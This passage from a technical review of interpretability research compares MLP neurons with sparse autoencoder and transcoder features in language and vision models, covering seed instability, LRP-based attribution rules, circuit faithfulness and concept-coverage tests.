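The disagreement between the remaining SAEs shrinks to zero as their reconstruction error does, but real SAEs have substantial errors. On Pythia-160M, decoder vectors from two top-k SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 after matching. Yet of the features that at least one SAE activated on an input, only 40% were active in both. With 40 active features in each SAE, about 23 are shared.

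Nelson and colleagues tried to increase the overlap. Allowing negative activations, so that one feature can represent two opposites, raised it to 63% on Pythia but barely changed it on the image model DINOv2. Adding a more powerful encoder and a term that favours perpendicular features raised the overlap to 99.7% on the simpler of two artificial datasets. On Pythia, an SAE of the same design had the lowest reconstruction error of all the SAEs, but its overlap was only 38%. The theorem describes when agreement must occur, but nobody has yet trained an SAE on a real model that comes close to such agreement.

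### What instability means for a match with neurons

Suppose two SAEs each have a feature whose cosine with the positive axis of the same neuron is at least 0.94. Each feature lies within 20 degrees of that axis, so the two lie within 40 degrees of each other and have a cosine of at least about 0.77. They would count as the same feature under the usual threshold of 0.7 for decoder cosine. So a feature with no such counterpart in other runs can't be a reliable match for a neuron, even if it points exactly along the neuron's axis in one run.

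Instability therefore rules out a complete one-to-one match between neurons and the features of a typical top-k SAE. There are also too many features for such a match. Nelson and colleagues' SAEs have 4,096 features for 768 coordinates, so at least 81% of the features would have no coordinate of their own.

But many features are stable, and the argument doesn't prevent those from matching neurons. Stable features don't have to match neurons, though. In the rotated layer, every good SAE would find fur and wheels, but neither feature corresponds to a single neuron. Neurons are trivially reproducible because a trained network has only one set of them, but this doesn't make them better units.

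Anyone who reports a match should therefore test it across several seeds and compare it with chance. A random direction in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.12 with its closest axis, so a cosine of 0.2 is above chance but far from a match. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* shows that, when training was limited, SAEs could seem to have finished learning based on their reconstruction error even though their decoder vectors were hardly more alike across seeds than random ones.

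We could also stop requiring one-to-one matches. Li tried to rebuild the decoder vectors of one SAE from those of another trained with a different seed. A single vector was enough to rebuild only 20% of them, and most of the others needed a combination. Combinations also recovered 57% of a graph of how features affect the next layer, while one-to-one matching recovered 22%.

In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) likewise count a direction as recoverable if it is a weighted sum of an SAE's decoder vectors with no negative weights. This test is too easy to pass unless we limit the number of vectors. In the layer with three features, neuron 2's axis is 0.58 times v₁ plus 1.15 times v₂, and the three vectors can produce every other direction in the plane too. Rocchi and colleagues therefore look for combinations of only a few features.

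### Which concepts can one unit pick out?

Neurons and SAE features can also fail to match a human concept for the same geometric reason. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of examples it applies to. A feature in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, and a ReLU neuron divides its input space in the same way. Either can therefore separate a concept only if a flat boundary can put all the concept's examples on one side and everything else on the other.

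Suppose a layer represents cold, mild and hot as −1, 0 and 1 along a line. One unit can pick out "hot" by being active above 0.5. No single unit can pick out "mild", because it lies between the other two. Two units can do so together if one is active above −0.5 and the other below 0.5. Each responds to two of the three temperatures and would look polysemantic, but only "mild" activates both. In general, several units can together isolate a concept if the region enclosed by its examples contains no others.

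Zhang and colleagues saw this in trained SAEs. For an artificial concept surrounded by others, the best single ReLU feature had an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.41, while seven features together reached 0.89. Top-k features are more flexible because each one's activity also depends on the other features. For 12 of 15 concepts from photographs and reviews, a single top-k feature gave the best result.

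According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate, while top-k SAEs suit concepts that differ in angle. Two SAEs of different types may therefore learn different features from the same layer, even if both train perfectly.

In Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues looked for the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the words starting with a given letter. Only 5% of these features corresponded closely to the letter. The one for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to mean something like "b near the start". On this reading, whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on our vocabulary, and a neuron that seems to mix two concepts may detect a single concept that we have no word for.

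For some concepts, a group of SAE features is a better unit of explanation than any single neuron or SAE feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week along curves or curved surfaces. An SAE could represent such a shape with a small group of features that are always active together, or with many features that each cover one part of it. In practice, SAEs mixed the two, so the shape was rarely visible from any one feature. To recover it, Bhalla and colleagues searched for groups of features that tended to be active together or to exclude one another.

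## Do the two kinds of unit agree in language models?

Researchers can explain a language model's prediction with its MLP neurons or with learned features, and compare the results. They have asked whether circuits of neurons can be as small and accurate as circuits of features, and whether individual features match individual neurons. Comparing circuits requires good attribution scores for both kinds of unit, but basic LRP lacks suitable rules for several transformer operations.

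### LRP rules for transformers

According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks, not the MLP blocks. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues derived rules for the whole network, so one backward pass scores every neuron.

Normalisation is one of the difficult operations. Transformers repeatedly divide a list of activations by its overall size, so doubling every activation leaves the result the same. Activation times gradient then gives contributions that sum to zero, as they did for CLIP's cosine similarity. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant, so relevance passes through the division unchanged.

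Products cause the opposite problem. An attention layer multiplies information from each token by an attention weight, and both factors depend on the input. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the product is 2. Multiplying each factor by its gradient also gives 2, so the two contributions add up to 4, twice the product. AttnLRP gives each factor half of the product's relevance, which is 1 here.

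The attention weights come from a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Two inputs of zero produce two weights of 0.5, so part of the output doesn't come from any input. Achtibat and colleagues account for this with the rule

Rᵢ = xᵢ(R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ),

where xᵢ is an input, sᵢ is the corresponding weight and R′ᵢ is the relevance of that weight. Inputs of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24. The other 0.76 goes to the constant part of the softmax.

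To test the rules, the researchers replaced input tokens one at a time, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. A good method produces a large area, because the prediction collapses quickly when the most relevant tokens are replaced first and slowly when the least relevant are. For Llama 2 7B predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.93. An earlier version of LRP that passed no relevance through the softmax scored 7.85, integrated gradients scored 4.05, and input times gradient scored 0.18.

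AttnLRP also scores neurons inside the model. When the small language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", one of the most relevant neurons was number 3948 in layer 17. The sentences that activated it most were about cold weather, and its output weights promoted words such as "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing". When Achtibat and colleagues switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This shows that a single neuron can have a recognisable effect, but they picked out a few striking cases and did not measure how common such neurons are.

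### Relevance patching

To find out how much a component matters, researchers can copy its activation from a run on a different input and see how the output changes. This is called activation patching, and it requires a separate run for every component. The cheaper alternative multiplies the change in activation by a gradient, as Marks and colleagues did for SAE features. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

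score = (a′ − a) · ρ.

Here a is the component's activation on the original input, a′ is its activation on the other input, and ρ is its relevance divided by a. RelP stands for "relevance patching".

RelP treats the divisors in normalisation layers as constants, like AttnLRP, but it also freezes the attention weights. Relevance in an attention layer therefore flows only through the information the layer copies, not through the calculation of where to attend.

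Newer language models also have *gated* MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. Its activation is

a = g · σ(g) · u,

where g and u are the readings and σ(g) lies between 0 and 1. RelP freezes σ(g) and applies the half rule to the remaining product. For g = 2 and u = 3, σ(g) is 0.88 and the activation is 5.28. Without the half rule, each reading would get 5.28, twice as much in total as the neuron has to divide. With it, each gets 2.64.

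Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences about one person giving something to another, with the two names swapped. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for gradient-based scores and 0.956 for RelP's. The improvement was smaller for attention layers. These correlations are for scores added up over a layer's coordinates, so they don't show how accurate RelP is for single neurons.

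Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also repeated Marks and colleagues' search for circuits in Pythia-70M. RelP found feature circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, in one step instead of ten. Even with RelP, circuits of neurons had to be many times larger than circuits of features to be as faithful.

### Circuits of neurons can be as small

Arora and colleagues argued at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that such comparisons had used the wrong neurons. Earlier circuit studies had treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as neurons, rather than the activations just before the layer's final matrix, which have a privileged basis. If one of these activations adds a little to each of 100 output coordinates, a circuit may need all 100 coordinates to reproduce its effect.

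Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the four subject–verb agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues. Each task had 300 pairs of sentences for choosing a circuit and 40 for testing it. They scored every unit, kept the k units with the highest scores, and set all other units of the same kind to their average activations. For comparison, they did the same with SAE features from Llama Scope, a public collection with eight times as many features as the layer has coordinates.

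Let m be the model's preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one. A circuit C in a model M has

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m(C) is the preference when only the circuit works normally, and m(∅) is the preference when every unit is ablated. *Completeness* uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. For example, suppose the preference is 4 in the full model and 0 with every unit ablated. If it is 3.6 with the circuit alone and 0.4 without the circuit, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0, so despite the name, low completeness is better.

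With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP closed that gap, and faithfulness and completeness were nearly perfect with about 200 neurons. RelP improved circuits of SAE features only slightly for MLP outputs and not at all for the residual stream.

The researchers got similar results in two Gemma 2 models, and when they chose circuits without using the second sentence in each pair. As in Marks and colleagues' study, the comparison favoured SAEs by counting each reconstruction error as a single unit. But the tests of neurons left the attention layers running normally, so the 200 neurons are not the model's entire mechanism for agreement.

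A circuit also includes the connections between its units. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections, far too many for a person to read, to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

### From Dallas to Austin

Subject–verb agreement is a simple task, so Arora and colleagues also examined 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model could first identify Texas and then recall its capital, Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had used features from a type of transcoder to find evidence of these steps in another model.

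In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, RelP gave 257 neurons a score of at least 0.5% of the output for the Dallas question. The researchers picked 23 of these with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The same categories had appeared in the earlier study.

Strengthening or weakening any group except "state" changed the model's answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the most likely answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

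The circuit's neurons are less tidy than their groups suggest. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The researchers also selected the 23 neurons by their descriptions, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the other 234 are easy to interpret.

A small circuit can contain neurons that have more than one meaning. Suppose a neuron responds to both plural subjects and HTTP requests. Sentences about secretaries and cars don't mention HTTP requests, so the neuron would work as well there as a feature that responds only to plural subjects. Equal circuit size and faithfulness also don't show that the neurons and features are the same units, because neither measure compares their directions or activations.

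### Does the same circuit appear in every example?

If a circuit explains how a model does a task, we might expect many of the same units to matter in each example. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this in five language models, using 1,000 examples from each of six tasks, including addition and science questions. Each example's circuit was the 10% of units with the highest scores. The circuit for the whole task was the set of units that appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples.

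The study measured how much of a typical example's circuit belonged to the task circuit. It also compared the accuracy lost on a task after ablating its own circuit with the average loss after ablating the other tasks' circuits. The last column shows the difference.

| Units | Scoring method | Share of an example's circuit that recurs | Extra accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
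| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Large components recur in most examples, but ablating them damages other tasks almost as much as the one being studied. The few neurons that recur are much more specific to the task.

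Low recurrence doesn't necessarily conflict with the 200-neuron circuits in Llama. Ten per cent of a model's neurons is at least 22,900 units, most of which probably contribute little to any one example. Arora and colleagues' sentences also followed fixed templates, so the same information was always in the same position. But when the recurrence study kept only the top 1% of neurons, they still recurred much less than larger components.

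In Gemma-2-2B, SAE features behaved much like neurons and recurred only slightly more often. Ablating a task's own features removed 28.3% more of the original accuracy than ablating another task's features, compared with 29.7% for neurons. This comparison covers one model, but it provides no evidence that switching from neurons to features solves the problem.

The scoring method also mattered. For the same task, the neuron circuits found with RelP and with integrated gradients shared only 16% of their combined neurons. We should therefore score neurons and features with the same method before concluding that they give different explanations.

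### Feature circuits depend on a cutoff

Another source of instability in circuits of top-k SAE features is that switching off one feature usually changes which features are active in the next layer. Li found that even reducing a feature's activation by 10% did this in 19–25% of cases.

When switching off one feature changed which features were active in the next layer, the features that turned on or off accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in that layer's feature activations. In an SAE with a plain ReLU, which doesn't limit the number of active features, the share was only 5%. The problem therefore comes mainly from the top-k cutoff. A feature that moves just above the cutoff jumps from zero to a substantial activation, whereas a ReLU feature rises gradually from zero.

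The errors grow when a graph passes through several SAEs. Li predicted the effect of an intervention two layers later. The typical error was 88% of the actual change when the prediction went through the middle layer's SAE, compared with 5% when it stayed in the model's own residual stream. The middle SAE's reconstruction leaves out a change that the next layer can still use.

The cutoff also makes graphs from different training runs look less alike. Li rebuilt one SAE's graph from combinations of another's features. Using all of the second SAE's features recovered 85% of the connections between active features, but using only its active ones recovered just 47%. Adding the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff made up about three quarters of the difference, so much of the missing structure was in features that had narrowly failed to activate.

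MLP neurons avoid this problem because no encoder selects them and they have no reconstruction error. Some of any difference between a neuron graph and an SAE graph may come from the cutoff rather than from how the model works.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

The most direct test of whether the two kinds of unit overlap uses transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) found that transcoders were at least as accurate and interpretable as SAEs, though they also leave an error that may contain important information.

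Transcoder features are easy to compare with neurons because each reads one direction from the layer's input and writes another to its output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if both its directions closely matched those of a single neuron.

In a gated MLP, a neuron has two input directions, one for each of the readings g and u. A large positive activation requires both readings to be high, so Shabalin and Piotrowski used the sum of the two directions. A large negative activation requires a high g and a low u, so they used the difference. Each neuron therefore counts as two possible features, one for each sign of its activation.

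The standard was a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis, on both the input and output sides. This is demanding because random directions in such large layers are almost perpendicular. In most of the 13 public transcoders examined, the features that met the standard formed a separate cluster.

In the late layers of Gemma models, the share of features that matched a neuron rose from 5.9% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 37.1% in the one with 27 billion. Part of this increase occurred because the larger models had more neurons while the transcoders stayed the same size. Matching features were active more than ten times as often as others, so their share of feature activations was higher than their share of features, rising from 57.9% in the smallest model to 82.8% in the largest.

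Early layers had few matches. In Gemma 3 4B, matches made up almost none of the activations in the first layers but more than half from the middle of the model onwards. In circuits, matches made up at least 40% of the features in the last third of the layers for every transcoder except one, which had about 38%.

In the tests from the previous section, neurons and their matching features agree closely but not completely. A neuron's activation predicts very well whether its matching feature is active, but in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the feature was active only about a third as often as the neuron. The feature seems to represent only the neuron's strong activations of one sign.

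This could make the feature easier to interpret than the neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the examples that activated neurons most strongly were about as coherent as those for transcoder features, but neurons did noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations. So two units can point in the same direction even though one has more meanings than the other.

### Are the other features real?

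Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that neuron features are the most reliable part of a transcoder. They trained pairs of top-k transcoders that differed only in random seed and counted the features that appeared in both.

| Features in each transcoder | Found with both seeds | Match a neuron | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

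The share of recurring features that matched a neuron fell from 78% in the smallest transcoder to 48% in the largest, while the number without a match grew from 2,200 to 11,500. So wider transcoders find more reproducible features that differ from neurons, although these made up only about 3% of activations in the largest one.

In these transcoders, neuron features also accounted for 13–25% of activations, much less than in the public ones for Gemma. The overlap between neurons and features therefore depends on how researchers train the transcoder. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized each encoder direction to a neuron's direction, the share of features whose encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with at least one neuron's rose from 11% to 92%.

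Their other evidence comes from comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change after a small change in each input. In one layer, the two Jacobians had a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. Neuron features thus account for nearly all of the agreement, but at 0.3, even the complete transcoder is a poor approximation of how the MLP responds to small changes.

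Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced MLP layers with only their most active neurons plus a trained linear correction. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, even though the transcoders reproduced the MLPs' outputs more accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reproduce seems to matter little to the model's output, as with the standard SAEs that Braun and colleagues studied.

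But features can represent things that no single neuron does. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for units that detect each one. For 76% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. To translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons that each had several meanings, while the transcoder had features for "red" that combined two to four neurons.

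Such features are easier to name, but the researchers are unsure whether the model uses them as units. They also mainly studied transcoders, whose training encourages them to copy an MLP's neurons. An SAE trained on the residual stream has no neurons to copy, so we can't expect the same overlap.

### Reading features from the weights

If transcoder features resemble neurons, researchers should be able to interpret them in the same way, by looking at their weights. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, use the fact that an earlier feature i directly contributes

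aᵢ(vᵢ · wⱼ)

to a later feature j at the same token. The activation aᵢ depends on the text, but the product of the decoder vector vᵢ and the encoder direction wⱼ does not. If this product is 0.5, an activation of 4 always adds 2 to the later feature's reading, leaving aside normalisation and indirect paths.

The WeightLens method first finds tokens whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them at the model's input) align unusually well with a feature's encoder. It adds tokens already associated with strongly connected earlier features, then runs the model and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature. It doesn't need a large collection of texts or another language model to describe the feature.

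WeightLens produced confirmed descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. These descriptions were usually at least as clear as those based on activating texts, and better at predicting what would activate the feature. But they more often missed other inputs that activated it, probably because many features also depend on context. Descriptions based on activating texts also tended to be poor for the features that WeightLens couldn't describe.

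A second method, CircuitLens, takes context into account. For each text that activates a feature, it records which earlier features and attention heads contributed, then groups texts with similar contributors. PURE does something similar for neurons. By isolating the tokens that contributed through attention, the researchers found that one Gemma feature, which had seemed to respond to assorted words, responded to things already mentioned in the text or marked with words like "the" and "this".

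CircuitLens would find one group for each transcoder feature if every feature had a single cause. It found an average of 1.05 groups per feature in Gemma's first layer, but 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. Golimblevskaia and colleagues see clear polysemanticity in layer 7. But they think some groups are variants of the same circuit, and a feature with one meaning can have several causes, so the averages probably overstate the number of meanings. Even so, researchers who replace neurons with transcoder features may have to split some of those features too.

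## Do the two kinds of unit agree in image models?

A direct test would score a layer's channels with CRP, train an SAE on the same layer and score its features too, then compare the two explanations of the same predictions. We know of no published study that does this. The existing evidence is indirect. Some studies measure how easy channels are to interpret, and others look for things that SAE features represent but the network's own units do not.

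### Scoring how clear a channel is

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, score units automatically. For each channel, their method collects the images that activate it most and uses CRP to crop each image to the part that mattered. A second image model, DINOv2 by default, turns every crop into a list of numbers, so that similar crops get similar lists. Three scores then use the cosine similarity between lists:

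- *Clarity* is the average similarity between all pairs of a channel's examples.
- *Polysemanticity* sorts the examples into two clusters, adds up the lists in each cluster, and subtracts the similarity of the two sums from 1.
- *Redundancy* describes a whole layer. It takes each channel's similarity to the channel most like it and averages these values over the layer.

A channel can have low clarity because its examples cover several themes or because examples of a single theme vary widely. Suppose a channel's four examples are two identical dogs and two identical cars, and dogs and cars have a similarity of 0. Two of the six pairs match, so clarity is 0.33, and polysemanticity is 1. If the examples are instead four very different dogs, with a similarity of 0.3 between every pair, clarity is almost the same at 0.3, but polysemanticity is only 0.54. That is still well above zero for a channel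 with one theme, because the method always makes two clusters. The polysemanticity score is therefore better for comparing channels than for counting polysemantic ones.

An analyst can't assume that highly redundant channels can be merged. The stripes of a zebra and a striped fish look alike, but a network that distinguishes the two animals may use the two kinds of stripes differently, as VGG-16 did with its channels for buttons.

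The researchers checked the scores against the judgements of more than 218 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants rated how clear a set of images was, counted its themes, or picked the odd one out of three sets. The scores correlated with these judgements at above 0.74. In the odd-one-out task, people were right 85.6% of the time, and the computed similarities were right more than 97% of the time.

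The analysis kept 218 of 306 results. Most of the filters removed people who did badly on questions with a known answer, which is reasonable. But the similarity study also dropped people whose confidence didn't fall as the sets looked more alike, which may have increased the agreement. All the images came from ResNet channels, so the studies don't show that the scores work equally well for transformers or SAE features.

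### Which networks have clear channels?

In the SemanticLens paper, Dreyer and colleagues compared popular ImageNet classifiers using the units in the layer before the output. They found clearer units in ResNets than in vision transformers and attributed this to the ReLU, which ties a high activation to a specific pattern in the input. Vision transformers often use other nonlinearities, which make it easier for signals to overlap across many units.

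The comparison is somewhat unfair to transformers. In a ResNet, the layer before the output contains channels just after a ReLU, whereas in a standard vision transformer it is the end of the residual stream, where little in the architecture favors features that line up with the axes. Neurons inside the transformer's MLP layers might do better. The researchers also had no version of CRP for vision transformers, so they cropped the transformers' example images using enlarged activation maps, which may have left more background in them.

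Width seems to matter as well. The narrow ResNet18 had more polysemantic channels, while the larger ResNet101 had more redundant ones. This fits the account of superposition from the first section, but these networks also differ in depth and accuracy. When the team trained networks on a small part of ImageNet, polysemanticity was only slightly lower in ResNet50 (89.3%) than in ResNet34 (91.5%), although ResNet50 has four times as many channels in this layer (2,048 versus 512).

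Training changes the channels too. One version of ResNet50 has a channel for mop-like textures, which it uses for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. A more thoroughly trained version, ResNet50v2, has a channel specific to the dog. The mop channel might count as polysemantic because its examples show both mops and dogs, although it may detect a single texture. Simpler training tasks also seem to produce vaguer channels. A ResNet50 trained only to tell animals from objects had a clarity of 29.8%, compared with 44.3% for one trained to name the individual classes.

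The experiment most relevant to a comparison with SAEs added an L1 penalty on the activations of the layer before the output during the classifier's training. An SAE uses the same kind of penalty, but here it applied to the network's own units. The table shows each score without and with the penalty.

| Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.0% → 60.2% | 91.5% → 67.0% | 84.4% → 44.8% |
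| ResNet50 | 47.7% → 56.4% | 89.3% → 87.7% | 89.1% → 70.7% |
| VGG-13 | 41.8% → 52.1% | 83.3% → 83.2% | 81.6% → 52.9% |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.6% → 48.0% | 84.8% → 71.8% | 79.1% → 82.8% |

Clarity rose in all four networks, but polysemanticity hardly changed in two of them, and redundancy rose in one. Sparsity can therefore make channels easier to interpret without adding units to the layer. The sparsity penalty doesn't help explain an existing network, because training with it produces a different one.

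### What SAEs find in a convolutional network

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier that other researchers had already studied channel by channel. At each position in an image, a layer has one activation per channel. The SAE decomposes this list of activations into features, so each feature, like each channel, has an activation at every position.

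Some of the best-understood channels in InceptionV1 detect curves, each at its own orientation. Gorton tested channels and SAE features on artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some features closely matched the known channels, while others responded to orientations that no channel covered.

The gaps could make CRP's explanations misleading. A curve at 45 degrees might activate the channels for 0 and 90 degrees equally, just as fur activated both neurons in the rotated layer. CRP would then divide the relevance between them, and someone who trusted the channels' labels would report two curves that aren't in the picture. An SAE feature for 45 degrees would get all the relevance.

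But the extra features don't prove that the network has a separate detector for each of those orientations. Orientation varies continuously, so another training run might produce features at other angles, as in the earlier example of the days of the week.

Gorton also found channels that SAEs split into simpler parts. One channel responded to boundaries with fur on one side, and the SAE had one feature for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. A different channel responded to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. With a stronger L1 penalty, the third feature became weaker and the other two became stronger, which suggests that the third was at least partly a flaw of the first SAE.

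Gorton thinks these selected examples reflect a general trend, but doesn't test this systematically or measure how the new features affect the classifier's output. The results show that channels and SAE features can agree closely for part of a layer and differ for the rest, but not how large each part is.

A feature can also be spread over channels in different branches of a layer. Many of InceptionV1's layers have several branches, each with its own filter size. Gorton first trained SAEs on single branches, expecting most features to stay within one. In a later SAE trained on all the branches of one layer, even the feature most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weights there, and many features seemed spread across branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers.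 An analyst who looks at the most relevant channel in one branch may therefore see only part of a feature.

### How many concepts do the units cover?

For transformers, researchers have compared SAE features with coordinates of the residual stream. In the CLIP study from the section on relevance, Dreyer and colleagues labeled each unit with the ImageNet class name that best fitted its most activating images, choosing from many thousands of names. The SAE features received 5,363 different labels, while PCA directions received fewer than 500. The model's own coordinates also covered a much less diverse set of concepts than the SAE features.

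Much of this difference may come from the number of units. Each unit gets one label, and the CLIP layer examined most closely has 1,024 coordinates, so neither the coordinates nor the PCA directions could have received more than 1,024 labels. The SAE had 17,455 features that were active on at least 20 images, about three for every label. The comparison doesn't include the same number of random directions, which might also have received many labels.

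Most of these SAE features were also hard to interpret, so many of the 5,363 labels may describe their features poorly. The study found a weak tendency for features active on fewer images to be harder to interpret.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) include a random baseline in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They use WordNet, a database that arranges the ImageNet classes in a hierarchy, with "whale" above several species, for example. For each unit, they find the smallest WordNet group that contains all the classes that activate it. The unit's *coverage* is the share of that group's classes that activate the unit. A unit that is active for three of the four classes in its group has a coverage of 0.75.

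| Units in DINOv2, all layers | Number of units | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| SAE features | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |

The SAE clearly found something that random directions did not. Some of the 479 features may represent single classes, since a unit that is active for only one class also has a coverage of 1. But in one of the last layers, 90 features fully covered a group of several classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. The 479 features are still only about 0.1% of the total. A feature for stripes or snow would do badly on this test, because WordNet doesn't group animals and objects by texture or background.

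Olson and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers on each network's final activations and on the SAE features for the same layer.

| Network | ImageNet photographs | Pencil sketches | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2% → 83.8% | 62.2% → 63.4% | 75.2% → 66.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7% → 81.9% | 53.5% → 53.8% | 57.5% → 55.8% |
| ResNet | 80.1% → 78.3% | 28.8% → 25.4% | 27.3% → 23.2% |

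Each cell gives the figure for the original activations first, then the figure for SAE features. The SAE helped the two transformers on photographs and sketches but made the ResNet worse on every dataset. Olson and colleagues think the ResNet did worse because it was trained only on ImageNet and its activations are less general. A simpler explanation is that a ResNet's training prepares its last channels for a linear classifier, so replacing them with an imperfect reconstruction would help little. This test measures how useful the units are for classification, not how easy they are to understand.

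### Testing features against labelled concepts

An SAE can produce thousands of features without any of them matching a concept that people recognise. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, ECCV 2026) tests whether features match such concepts, using two collections of images that people had already labelled. The labels cover attributes of birds, such as a spotted breast, in one collection and objects in everyday scenes in the other. The SAEs were trained on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2 and had between 128 and 4,096 features.

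The first test treats each feature as on or off and uses the F1 score to measure how well the feature predicts a label. Because an SAE may split a concept across several features, the test also scores selected groups of up to three, counting a group as on if any member is on. It then subtracts the score that an untrained SAE gets in the same way, since a longer list of features will contain more accidental matches.

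A feature can predict a label without representing it. For example, a feature that responds to water can predict a bird label if most birds with that label are swimming. For the second test, Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, for example by changing a bird's breast from plain to spotted or removing an umbrella from a street scene. If, across 100 such pairs of birds, the features matched to "spotted" switch on in 60 pairs and those matched to "plain" switch off in 50, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 out of a possible 2.

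Groups of features matched the labels better than single features did for every type of SAE. So even when an SAE represents a concept, the best unit of explanation is often a small group of features. The method can still miss some groups, because it counts a group as on when any of its features is on. If one feature responds to stripes and another to bellies, for example, a striped belly requires both to be on.

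Larger SAEs were not always better. On the bird images, matching with CLIP was best at 512 features for BatchTopK SAEs and 256 for Matryoshka SAEs, both fewer than the number of coordinates in CLIP's output. For top-k SAEs, matching improved up to 2,048 features, but the score on edited images peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply, so some of the matches in the larger SAEs seem to have been coincidences. The best size probably depends on the data, since the bird images contain far fewer concepts than the images CLIP usually handles.

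All the SAEs scored well below linear classifiers trained on the labels, so CLIP's activations contain information about these attributes that the SAEs didn't represent as separate features or small groups of features. The main comparison doesn't include CLIP's own coordinates, so it doesn't show whether SAE features match the labels better than those coordinates do.

Klotz and colleagues also compared their two scores with older ones on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. Their own scores were clearly lower without training, but the *monosemanticity score*, which measures the similarity between images that activate a feature, hardly changed. Clarity may have the same problem, because it is also an average similarity between images. If a trained SAE's features are clearer than a network's channels, an untrained SAE's features might be too, so the comparison should include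 one.

### Can a description predict a feature's activity?

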